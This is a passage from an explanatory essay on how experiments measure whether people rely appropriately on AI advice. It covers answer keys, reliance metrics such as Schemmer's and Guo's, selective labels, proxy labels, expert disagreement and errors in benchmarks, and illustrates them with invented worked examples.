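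Real panels would agree on many tweets, which makes the problem smaller. If the agent beats chance across all the tweets by both panels' answer keys, adding noise lowers its accuracy by both keys, and the original agent still ranks above the noisy one. The order reverses only if the agent does worse than chance by one of the keys.

### Unnatural mistakes

Even with a perfect answer key, noise would have a psychological drawback, because the mistakes it creates don't resemble the agent's own. When the agent's accuracy falls from 90% to 66%, 34 of every 100 answers are wrong. Seven of those are the agent's original mistakes, and the other 27, about four in five, are answers it had right before the experimenter reversed them.

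An AI's natural mistakes tend to be on hard cases, and Zhang and colleagues found that people often struggle with the same cases as the AI. Added noise causes mistakes on easy cases too. Ines's noisy agent will eventually predict that a surgeon with a doctorate earns less than $50,000. She will probably notice the mistake and reject the prediction, and she may lose more trust in the agent than she would in one that is naturally right 66% of the time. An experiment with noise could therefore make people look better at catching an AI's mistakes than they are with real systems.

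Noise is a particular problem in studies of explanations, which Miller's designs are meant for. Suppose a classifier calls a tweet offensive and highlights an insult as the reason. If the experimenter adds noise by reversing the verdict but keeps the highlight, the explanation contradicts the answer. Participants could then spot the altered answers by looking for contradictions, and the explanations would seem to help people judge the agent when they had only revealed which answers were altered.

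The experimenter could make the mistakes more natural by reversing only the answers about which the agent is least confident. But this gives up much of the advantage of random reversals. Suppose the 90% agent is right on 70% of the least confident 30% of its answers. Reversing all of these lowers its accuracy by 12 points, whereas reversing the same number at random would lower it by 24. If the agent is right on fewer than half of them, reversing them improves its accuracy, and the experimenter wouldn't know without an answer key.

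*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the kind of mistake affects trust when accuracy stays the same. Its 364 participants imagined being either military operators looking for threats or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw 14 images classified by an AI system, said whether they agreed with each classification, and then saw the correct answer. For most participants, exactly one classification was wrong, and it always marked something harmless as dangerous. This mistake was either severe or mild, as rated by a separate group of 117 people, and came at the start, at the end or at a random position. The table gives average trust on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

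| | Mistake at the start | Random position | Mistake at the end | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Every system that made a mistake was right on 13 of 14 images, but average trust in these systems ranged from 2.72 to 3.30. People who saw one mild mistake trusted the system about as much as people who saw none, even though the system with the mistake was less accurate.

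The results are firmer for severity than for timing. The averages of the two groups that saw no mistake differ by 0.14, even though severity could not have affected them, which gives a rough idea of how large a difference chance can produce. The averages for a severe mistake at the end and one at the start differ by 0.26. All the significant differences that Freel and colleagues list are in the military setting, and they are between a severe late mistake and either a mild mistake or none, rather than a severe mistake made earlier. When the researchers left out the groups without mistakes, the evidence that timing and severity interact also weakened, to a p-value of 0.08.

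Lower trust after a severe mistake may well be warranted. If people rely on a system to avoid dangerous mistakes, a system that makes them is less trustworthy than an equally accurate one that doesn't. It is harder to justify trusting a system less because of when it made a mistake, since one mistake in 14 is the same record wherever it falls, unless people have reason to think the system is getting worse. Participants received the same hourly pay whatever they answered, so the scores measure only perceived trust.

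*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* also found that trust can differ when performance is equal. In this online study, people were less willing to rely on a swarm of robots when its individual robots were deteriorating, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets the swarm acquired. Their reluctance could be sensible, because a swarm that is losing robots may soon start to miss targets. Two agents can therefore match on the one measure the experimenter has equalised and still give people different reasons to trust them.

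## What does knowing the right answer to every question add?

An experimenter who has an answer key for every question can use one agent instead of two, check which of its answers are right, and choose how much right and wrong advice Ines sees. This method, called instance-level manipulation, gives finer control, according to Miller, because the experimenter can count separately how often a participant accepts bad advice and how often she rejects good advice. Comparing two whole agents can show that Ines trusts the better one more, but she may still follow its advice when it is wrong.

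### A trust coefficient

Miller's example of this design is *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019), which tries to express trust as a single number. Schmidt and Biessmann asked workers on Mechanical Turk to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and book descriptions into nine categories. Some workers saw plain text, while others saw text with highlights on the three words that best explained a model's prediction, according to one of two explanation methods, LIME and COVAR. The workers never saw the model or its predictions.

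The number is based on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one list of answers reveals about another:

trust coefficient = (information shared by the person's answers and the model's predictions) / (information shared by the person's answers and the true labels)

Schmidt and Biessmann divide both amounts by the average time people took to answer. That time is the same whichever list the answers are compared with, so it cancels out. The coefficient therefore reflects agreement but not time, although they say it reflects both.

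A coefficient above 1 means people's answers reveal more about the model's predictions than about the truth, which Schmidt and Biessmann interpret as too much trust. They take a coefficient below 1 to mean that people relied more on their own judgement. For film reviews, the coefficient was 0.713 without highlights, 0.961 with LIME and 1.215 with COVAR, so they concluded that COVAR made people trust the model too much. Yet the workers who saw COVAR's highlights were the most accurate, at 84.5%, compared with 78.0% for those who saw no highlights.

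Miller objects that the coefficient measures agreement rather than reliance. He is clearly right here, since nobody can rely on advice they haven't seen. He suggests turning the experiment into a trust fall, in which participants choose between the agent and themselves without seeing its answer or the explanation. The experimenter would still know which questions the agent gets right.

Miller also describes a coefficient of 1 as perfectly calibrated trust, which can't be right in general. Suppose an agent is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. A person who accepts all its correct answers and rejects all its wrong ones gets every question right. Her answers share 1 bit per question with the truth but only 0.19 bits with the agent's answers, so her coefficient is 0.19, and by Miller's reading she distrusts the agent too much. Someone who copies every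 answer scores 5.3, even if she has no way to spot the mistakes and would do worse alone. Mutual information also treats systematic disagreement like agreement, so a person who always chose the opposite of the agent's answer would score 5.3 too.

### Two people with the same switch rate

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two numbers instead of one, and calculate them from the two-stage design of the judge-advisor system. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

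relative AI reliance = (switches from a wrong answer to right advice) / (questions where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right)

relative self-reliance = (right answers kept despite wrong advice) / (questions where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong)

A perfect score on both is 100%. Suppose Ines and a second participant, Omar, each answer 100 of the income questions. Their first answers are the same, and 65 of them are right. Both then get advice from an agent that is right on 75 of the questions.

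| First answer | Advice | Questions | Ines switches | Omar switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| wrong | right | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both participants disagree with the agent 40 times and switch 20 times, so an experimenter would need an answer key to see that they behave in opposite ways.

| | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
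| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 18/25 = 72% | 7/25 = 28% |
| Relative self-reliance | 13/15 = 87% | 2/15 = 13% |
| Final accuracy | 81% | 59% |

Ines finishes well above the 65% she managed alone, while Omar would have done better to ignore the agent.

A real experiment shows why it helps to keep the two numbers separate. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. People therefore accepted more good advice and also more bad advice. The size of both effects is very uncertain, with confidence intervals of 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain and 1.0% to 24.6% for the loss.

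A single score can also make an explanation look more useful than it is. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the researchers analyzed right and wrong advice separately, they found no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If an agent is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will tend to raise the overall score, even if they follow it without judging its advice.

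### The trials that drop out

In the example, Ines and Omar already agreed with the agent on 60 of the 100 questions, so both of Schemmer's measures and the switch rate leave those questions out. Schemmer and colleagues add that a person who starts with the same answer as the agent but then changes it has relied neither on the agent nor on herself.

Other researchers keep these questions, and doing so can reverse the conclusion about a participant. The older measure of over-reliance takes all the wrong advice and counts how often the final answer matches it. Ines received wrong advice 25 times, and her final answer matched it 12 times, including the 10 questions where she had already made the same mistake herself.

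| | Counting every question | Counting only initial disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's over-reliance | 12/25 = 48% | 2/15 = 13% |
| Ines's under-reliance | 7/75 = 9% | 7/25 = 28% |

Ines's main problem is following the agent too readily under the older method, but being too stubborn under Schemmer's. Schemmer's method is better for measuring the effect of advice, since the agent didn't cause the 10 mistakes Ines had already made. But the older method also measures whether she catches an error that she and the agent share, which matters in practice.

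Researchers have not settled on either approach. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 took the older approach and 10 took Schemmer's. The other two labelled all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so researchers seem more worried about people relying on advice too much than too little. Final accuracy was still the most common measure, used in 16 studies. Raees and Papangelis only included studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, so answer keys are probably less common in trust research as a whole.

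Each measure uses even fewer trials than the switch rate, because the remaining trials are split between the two. In the example, relative AI reliance uses 25 questions and relative self-reliance uses 15. In an experiment with 15 questions instead of 100, they would use about four and two, and a mistake in the answer key could move a trial from one measure to the other. Some participants would have no usable trials for one of them.

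The remaining trials also differ from person to person. Relative AI reliance only includes questions that the participant first got wrong. For a strong participant these are mostly hard questions, while a weak participant gets many easy ones wrong too. If their scores differ, the cause may be how they treat advice or how hard their questions were.

### How well could they have done?

Suppose a third participant, Priya, gives the same first answers as Ines and then switches to the agent's answer whenever it differs from hers. Her relative AI reliance is 100%, her relative self-reliance is zero and her final accuracy is 75%. Whether she was wrong to switch every time depends on whether she could have told the good advice from the bad. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent's errors follow no pattern, a person who is less accurate than the agent should always follow the agent's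 advice. They designed their measures for errors that people have some chance of recognising.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, calculate how much better someone in Priya's position could have done. They compare people with an imaginary decision-maker who must choose between the person's own answer and the agent's. This decision-maker sees the question and both answers, and knows how often each source is right in such cases.

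Suppose that 20 of the 40 disagreements concern employees and 20 concern self-employed people. The agent is right about 18 of the employees but only seven of the self-employed. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Find the baseline, which is the better of two simple policies: always using one's own answer (65%) or always using the agent's (75%). The baseline is 75%.
2. Find the benchmark, which is the best accuracy anyone could expect using the available information. The ideal decision-maker follows the agent on employees and her own answer on the self-employed, and scores 50 + 18 + 13 = 81%.
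3. Find the best score possible at the participant's own switch rate. The gap between this and the benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the agent too often or too rarely.
4. Subtract the participant's actual score from the result of step 3. This gap is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the agent on the wrong questions.

The table adds a fourth participant, Sam, who also starts with the same answers and switches on 30 of the 40 disagreements, picked at random. The actual score listed for him is the average over all such random picks.

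| | Switch rate | Best score at that rate | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50% | 81% | 81% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Omar | 50% | 81% | 59% | 0 points | 22 points |
| Priya | 100% | 75% | 75% | 6 points | 0 points |
| Sam | 75% | 78% | 72.5% | 3 points | 5.5 points |

Omar follows the agent exactly as often as he should and does worst of all. His mistake is following it about the self-employed and ignoring it about employees, so telling him to trust it more or less would not address the problem. Priya follows it too often, but loses only six points as a result. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is six points here, to compare experiments with different scoring.

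Dividing the losses this way changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal's team had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because they led people to rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than they should have in every condition, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering people's general trust in the AI would have barely improved their results.

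Guo and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people working with an AI can outperform the AI alone. Comparing the baseline with the benchmark in a pilot would have revealed this.

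Their third example raises a problem for every measure that requires a first answer. In a study where participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, some answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and others saw it immediately. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer can therefore change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure, and the results may not show how people rely on advice they see immediately, as they often do in practice.

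### What the benchmark needs to know

To calculate the benchmark, researchers need a record of each trial that links the question, the participant's first answer, the agent's advice and the correct answer. They also need the final answer to measure the losses. If Ines is right 65% of the time and the agent 75%, the benchmark still depends on which questions each of them gets right. If the agent is right on every question that Ines gets right, perfect choices between their answers would reach only 75%. If they are never both wrong on the same question, perfect choices would reach 100%.

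Even complete records don't show what the ideal decision-maker could have known. If every question is unique, as with hotel reviews, the data contain only one correct answer for each, and a computer can "predict" it perfectly by looking it up. In the income example, that would put the benchmark at 90%, because Ines or the agent was right on all but 10 questions. No real person could expect to choose that well. Guo and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit and calculate a lower one by grouping similar questions, as the example did with employees and the self-employed. They use data they have set aside to check that the patterns in these groups aren't flukes.

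The benchmark also assumes knowledge that participants may lack. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, Omar's 22-point loss is evidence of bad reasoning only if he could have learned that the agent was weak on the self-employed. The method also works only for choices between two answers, so it doesn't fit tasks in which people average their own estimate with the agent's.

### An agent that is wrong half the time

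An experimenter with a perfect answer key still has to choose which questions to use. A good agent rarely gives bad advice. If it is right 95% of the time, it makes one mistake in 20 ordinary questions on average, and Ines's own first answer to that question may also be wrong. The experimenter may therefore want to show her 10 questions with right advice and 10 with wrong advice, to get enough data on both.

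But the agent in this experiment is right only half the time. Ines is right 65% of the time, so she would do better to ignore it than to follow it every time. In ordinary use, where the agent is right 95% of the time, she should follow it unless she has a strong reason not to. If she notices the agent's poor record in the experiment and becomes suspicious, she will seem more careful than she would be in ordinary use. If she doesn't notice, she will follow a lot of bad advice that she would rarely get outside the laboratory.

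The experimenter can partly correct for this with arithmetic. If Ines accepts 40% of the wrong advice in the experiment, and the real agent gives wrong advice on 5% of questions, she would accept wrong advice on about 2% of questions in ordinary use. This only works if she accepts the same share of wrong advice however common it is. That seems doubtful, since people in the colour-identification experiment by Holland and colleagues depended on the aid more when it was more reliable.

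An agent's natural mistakes cluster on hard questions, so an experimenter who sorts questions by whether the agent was right also sorts them partly by difficulty. A participant who accepts a lot of wrong advice may do so because she had no idea of the answer rather than because she trusts the agent too much.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, avoided this by preparing both right and wrong advice for the same questions, much as some clinical trials plant errors in the advice doctors see. Each of their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice that the researchers had generated beforehand with GPT-4o, a language model, and assigned at random. People given right and wrong advice faced the same question, so its difficulty could not explain a difference between them.

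For the jars, whether following the advice was a mistake depends on the person's first guess as well as the correct answer. One jar held 856 jellybeans. Advice of 600 would be far too low, but it would still help someone who first guessed 400.

Bo and colleagues used the design to test three ways of making people more careful: a disclaimer, highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that didn't state its answer directly. All three tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. The interventions would have looked much more successful if the study had shown people only wrong advice.

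The drawback of this control is that deliberately created errors, like those added by noise, may not resemble the model's natural ones. The experiment also used only two logic questions. Having 400 participants makes the result more precise for those two questions, but doesn't show whether it would hold for others.

### How much depends on the questions picked?

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the choice of cases matters. The researchers showed 418 people in the United Kingdom an AI's assessments of skin lesions. Each person saw one of five packages of 15 cases and, for each case, rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. Participants made no diagnoses of their own, so the study measured perceived trust. The researchers knew the correct diagnosis for every case and included both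 right and wrong predictions in every package.

The introduction also came in five versions. One group saw no examples, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The last group also learned that small changes to an image, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly alter the prediction.

The study's main outcome was calibration, the distance between people's ratings and measures of the AI's performance such as its accuracy. On average, the package of cases explained 30.6% of the variation in the calibration of case-by-case trust, and the introduction added only 3.2%. For calibration of the accuracy estimates, the figures were 33.1% and 3.1%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw influenced them more than what they were told beforehand.

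These figures exaggerate the difference, because part of it comes from the way they were calculated. Most of the performance measures differed between packages. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of cases in one package and 75% in another, and every participant rates their trust at 70 out of 100 regardless of what they see. Ratings are then 10 points from the AI's accuracy in the first package and five points in the second. The package explains all the variation in calibration, even though it had no effect on trust.

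The raw trust ratings give a fairer comparison. The package explained 6.4% of the variation in these ratings and the introduction added 5.4%, so the two were almost equally important. This is still awkward for experimenters, because the researchers had set out to test the introduction, and many studies treat the choice of cases as a detail of preparation.

Ventura and colleagues could see this only because they used five packages. If everyone had judged the same 15 cases, they could not have told whether the results would hold for another 15. Experimenters can reduce the problem by drawing each participant's questions at random from a large pool, but then they need correct answers for the whole pool. Even five separate packages of 15 require 75 diagnoses.

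## Why is the right answer so often missing or disputed?

An experimenter who needs 75 diagnoses of skin lesions can probably get them from hospital records, but many other questions people seek advice on have no such record. Miller's complaint about missing or doubtful ground truth covers several problems with different solutions. For example, waiting a year will usually show whether a patient had cancer, but not whether someone chose the right career.

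| Why the answer is missing or disputed | Example | Is there one true answer? | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome comes late | cancer after a clear scan | yes, but nobody knows it yet | waiting |
| The decision hides the outcome | what a jailed defendant would have done if free | yes, but nobody will ever see it | random assignment |
| The record is of something else | cost of care instead of medical need | yes, but the record measures it badly | better measurement |
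| Experts disagree | a child's bone age | sometimes | a decisive test or an agreed standard |
| The question turns on values | whether a risk justifies jail | perhaps not | saying whose values the key reflects |
| Several answers are good | a chatbot's advice on a hard choice | no | judging parts or results |
| The answer is too hard to check | research-level chemistry | usually | more time and better-qualified checkers |

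### Outcomes that come late

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a large American hospital for 11 months as they tested five AI tools for reading medical images. Two of the tools looked for breast cancer. If such a tool wrongly labels a lump harmless, the mistake may not be discovered for a year or more. To test the tool that read ultrasound images, the hospital used biopsy results where it had them, a three-month follow-up where a doctor had recommended one, and, for most cases, a single radiologist's opinion.

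Suppose the tool marks a lump as suspicious, a doctor believes it, and the patient seems healthy three months later. An experimenter who treated that follow-up as the right answer would conclude that the tool was wrong and the doctor had relied on it too much. But if cancer appears after ten months, the tool and the doctor may well have been right.

Researchers can wait for the right answers if they only need to score people's reliance, but not if they need to give feedback or pay bonuses during the experiment. The hospital may also have replaced the tool by the time the answers are known. Some answers are never known. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that a patient who doesn't return may have had the right diagnosis, recovered despite a wrong one, or got worse.

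### Outcomes that the decision hides

Waiting won't reveal the right answer when the decision itself determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. For a defendant in jail, the right answer is what that person would have done if released.

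*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. If a loan officer approved someone whom an AI system would have rejected, the company could check whether that person repaid. If the officer rejected someone whom the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment to check. The table applies this to 1,000 invented applicants.

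| Officers' decision | Agent's advice | Applicants | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | 650 | 600 | 50 |
| approve | reject | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| reject | approve | 60 | unknown | unknown |
| reject | reject | 240 | unknown | unknown |

The agent was right about 620 of the 700 people who got loans. It would have approved 600 who repaid and rejected 20 who defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 300 it was right about, so its accuracy on all 1,000 is between 62% and 92%. That range is too wide for an experimenter to judge how far people should trust the agent.

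The comparison with the officers is less uncertain. When both reject an applicant, they are right or wrong together, so the last row doesn't affect the gap between them, and the only uncertainty comes from the 60 people in the third row. The officers were right about 630 of the 700 borrowers, ten more than the agent. If all 60 would have defaulted, the agent is seven percentage points behind the officers, and if all 60 would have repaid, it is five points ahead.

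Lakkaraju and colleagues narrow the uncertainty by using differences in how many people judges release. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are on record. The model then selects the riskiest of them to detain, until the number still released matches a stricter judge's. If the two judges had similar cases, the researcher can compare how many of the people released by the model and by the stricter judge went on to fail.

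An experiment can do better still. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran one at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring system recommended either cash bail or release without payment, and the judge saw its recommendation in randomly selected cases. Here, "held" means required to pay bail, although some of these defendants paid and went home.

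A judge can make two kinds of mistake, releasing someone who then offends or holding someone who would not have offended. Only the first shows up in the records. But the number of people held who would not have offended equals everyone held, minus those among them who would have. With a little rearranging:

error rate = 2 × (share released who offend) + (share held) − (share who would offend if released)

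All three shares are fractions of all defendants. Nobody knows the last one, so the judge's error rate can't be calculated. But because recommendations were assigned to cases at random, the last share should be about the same with and without a recommendation, so it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one error rate from the other. This assumes the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. The assumption would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants about the recommendation and that changed their behavior.

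In Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing them, but made no fewer mistakes overall. Although this result is useful for deciding whether to buy the system, it can't show whether the judge was right to follow any particular recommendation. The records may expose the mistake if the judge follows bad advice to release someone, but not if the bad advice was to hold them. An experimenter who counted only the visible mistakes would therefore miss over-reliance on harsh advice.

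### Records of something else

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra help to the patients with the greatest medical need. Hospitals don't record need directly, so a model might predict the cost of each patient's care instead. But a sick patient who can't get to a doctor costs very little, so even a model that predicted cost perfectly would put that patient near the bottom of the list. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found racial disparities in access to care resulting from such a choice of label. It also discusses other stand-ins, such as re-arrest for reoffending and managers' reviews for job performance.

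A doctor who overrides this model because she can see that the patient is ill has made a good decision, but if the experimenter's answer key is based on cost, it counts as under-reliance. Guerdan and colleagues knew of no experiment that had separated this kind of justified doubt from an unreasonable dislike of algorithms.

One review covered 72 experiments on human decisions with AI predictions, leaving out studies of language tasks. In 66 of them, about 92%, the researchers treated the recorded label as the thing people cared about. They also assumed that the person and the model had the same information and that the decision didn't affect the outcome. Only one of the remaining six looked at errors in the labels. The 66 results aren't necessarily wrong, because the label is sometimes exactly what people are trying to estimate, as it was in an experiment on counting jellybeans in a jar.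 But applying that experiment's results to hiring or child welfare is a problem, because the recorded label there may not be what people care about.

More data of the same kind won't fix a stand-in, because additional cost records still measure only cost. Researchers can check a model against other records that should reflect what the stand-in is meant to measure, such as hospital admissions. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which researchers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them about using it. If the label is re-arrest, one worry would be that the police catch some offenders and not others.

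### When experts disagree

At the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, the developers of all five tools had reported high accuracy, measured against answers that came mostly from experts. The developers of the bone-age tool, for example, reported 0.989 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But none of the five met expectations in the hospital's own trials. When the managers looked for reasons, they began to doubt the answers that they and the developers had used to judge the tools. "There's no gold standard," one manager said, adding that nobody knew whether the radiologist was right.

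The disagreements were of different kinds. If two radiologists disagree about whether a lump is cancer, one of them is wrong, and a biopsy will usually show which. But doctors estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray of a child's hand with pictures in a medical atlas, and hospitals use different atlases. Two doctors could give different ages and each be right by their own atlas. No further test will settle the disagreement, so someone has to choose a standard.

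The hospital used the average of two senior radiologists' estimates. If one says ten years and the other twelve, the answer key is eleven, which neither of them believes. A tool that estimates twelve is then counted as a year off, even though it agrees with one of the experts. Averaging makes sense if both estimates are attempts to measure the same thing, each with some random error, but less sense if the radiologists are following different standards.

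People who disagree about details can still agree about bad mistakes. The managers couldn't agree on the right way to outline a brain tumour, and they even criticised their own expert's outline when they looked at it closely. But one of the AI tool's outlines included half of the patient's scalp, which is wrong under any standard. An experimenter could use mistakes like that to study over-reliance without deciding exactly where the tumour ends. The drawback is that such mistakes are easier to spot.

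The answer keys were not necessarily to blame for everything that went wrong at the hospital. The developers of the tumour tool had used clean research images, while the hospital's images were messier, so the tool may really have performed worse there. Because the key was uncertain, the managers couldn't reliably tell how much of the disappointment was the tool's fault. They still went ahead with three of the five tools, partly because their existing methods were poor.

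### Values and open-ended questions

A judge who knew that a defendant had a 20% chance of reoffending would still have to decide whether that justified jail. *Judging facts, judging norms* describes courts that use such predictions in decisions about bail, sentencing and probation. It also reports that people label the same material differently depending on whether they are asked a factual question or asked whether something breaks a rule. An experimenter therefore can't use answers to a factual question as the answer key for a question about rules.

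Values can affect which agent is more trustworthy. D'Amour points out that a bad loan mainly hurts the lender, while a wrongly rejected application mainly hurts the applicant. Suppose agent A approves 10 people who default and rejects 40 who would have repaid, while agent B approves 30 who default and rejects 10 who would have repaid. B makes fewer mistakes, 40 to A's 50. But if a default is five times as bad as a wrong rejection, A's mistakes add up to 90 and B's to 160, so A is more trustworthy.

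An experimenter can choose the weights, tell participants what they are and pay them accordingly. She can test whether people relied on the agent sensibly given those weights, but not whether the weights were right. Philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have true answers. Their disagreement makes little practical difference to her, because she has no way to find an answer that people with different values would all accept.

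Open-ended advice is harder to score even when values aren't at issue. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user who asks a chatbot to choose between two options. The chatbot might argue for both, refuse to choose, or recommend one for a mix of good and bad reasons. An experimenter could score each claim separately, but the user's question may still have several good answers.

The same problem affects tests of AI models that ask which of two or more replies is better. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined seven benchmarks (standard sets of questions for testing AI), including four of this kind. Some items had no single defensible answer because the options were duplicates, the answer depended on a convention, or the replies were about equally good. Land and Bikel argue that such items may be usable for training, since the noise averages out over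 many examples, but make poor test questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging the result instead of the chatbot's reply. People who rely on the chatbot have relied on it appropriately if they reach their goal and over-relied if they don't. People who ignore the chatbot and fail have under-relied if relying on it would have worked. For some kinds of advice, the experimenter would have to check weeks later whether people reached their goal.

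This would let researchers study questions that have no answer key, but the definitions have two weaknesses. The first is that they count bad luck as over-reliance, so someone who takes excellent advice about a job interview and doesn't get the job is judged to have relied on the chatbot too much. Hullman and colleagues warn against this mistake with their umbrella example. The second is that to find under-reliance, the experimenter would need to know what would have happened if the person had followed the advice, which nobody saw. She could randomly give some people access to the chatbot and compare the two groups' outcomes, as in Dane County, but that would again tell her about the average effect of the advice, not about each person's decision.

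### Answers that are too hard to check

Some questions have a single true answer that the available judges can't verify. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from experts in many fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, later examined the biology and chemistry questions and estimated that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

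Scale AI, which helped make the exam, did its own check and found an error rate of 18%. The two checks may have used different questions and rules, but the gap shows how hard it is even to count the mistakes in such an answer key. FutureHouse has since released a smaller set of questions it has vetted. More checking is the right remedy here because the correct answers mostly exist, but it is expensive.

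Land and Bikel ran into the same limit with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that was one of their seven benchmarks. They treated its official answers as correct when evaluating their method, because checking them would have required experts in each field. For the other benchmarks, they used a language model, GPT-5.4, to combine the verdicts of several strong models on whether each answer was right.

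That is a sensible way to audit thousands of questions, but it's risky in a study of trust in AI. If the AI adviser and the model that checks the key make the same mistake, the wrong advice will match the key. A participant who correctly rejected it will seem to have trusted the adviser too little. The risk may grow as AI improves, since Ibrahim and colleagues expect the errors of more capable systems to be more convincing and so harder to detect.

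### Do experts agree often enough?

This problem is easy to overstate. Most people ask AI ordinary questions, not ones at the frontiers of chemistry, and competent experts usually agree on the answers. When they disagree, they can discuss the question or ask a third expert to decide, which researchers call adjudication. On this view, a careful experimenter can get a good enough answer key for nearly any practical task.

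Evidence from school mathematics supports this view. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared two teams' corrections to 100 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The teams agreed on 99 questions and disagreed on the other only because one team's expert had accidentally changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The answer keys to established exams are also fairly accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looked for mistakes in the keys to 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and found two, both in the exam for high-school students. The researchers reviewed only the questions that at most one of their AI models had answered correctly, so they could have missed other mistakes.

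Error rates in benchmarks are higher, but still modest on average. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites about 6.7% for MMLU. Land and Bikel analysed 19,164 items and flagged 874 on which better models were less likely to match the official answer. According to their AI check, the official answer was wrong or debatable for 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the rest, which implies a rate of roughly 6–7% overall.

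These averages hide large differences between subjects. The errors in MMLU are concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports that experts had found flaws in only nine of 373 MMLU questions, or 2.4%, so the rate depends a lot on which questions a researcher uses. In medicine, Lebovitz and colleagues cite estimates that diagnostic errors affect 10–20% of cases. Near-perfect agreement about school mathematics is no reason to expect the same from radiologists. If an agent is right 95% of the time, even a few mistakes in the answer key can greatly distort a count of how often people follow its wrong advice.

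Experts can also agree and be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that some answers in the key to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, treat percentage changes as fixed amounts. If a $20,000 car loses 10% of its value each year, it is worth $16,200 after two years, but someone who subtracts $2,000 twice gets $16,000. Several people could make that mistake independently. Land and Bikel also found that later benchmarks had copied errors from earlier ones, so a researcher who compares two benchmarks may find the same mistake in both.

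The experts may also all have worked from poor evidence. Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and at the hospital in Lebovitz's study, not doing so would count as malpractice. But the experts who labelled cases for the mammogram tool saw only the current image, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with the AI. Even if those experts had all agreed, their answers might have been worse than the ones they give at work.

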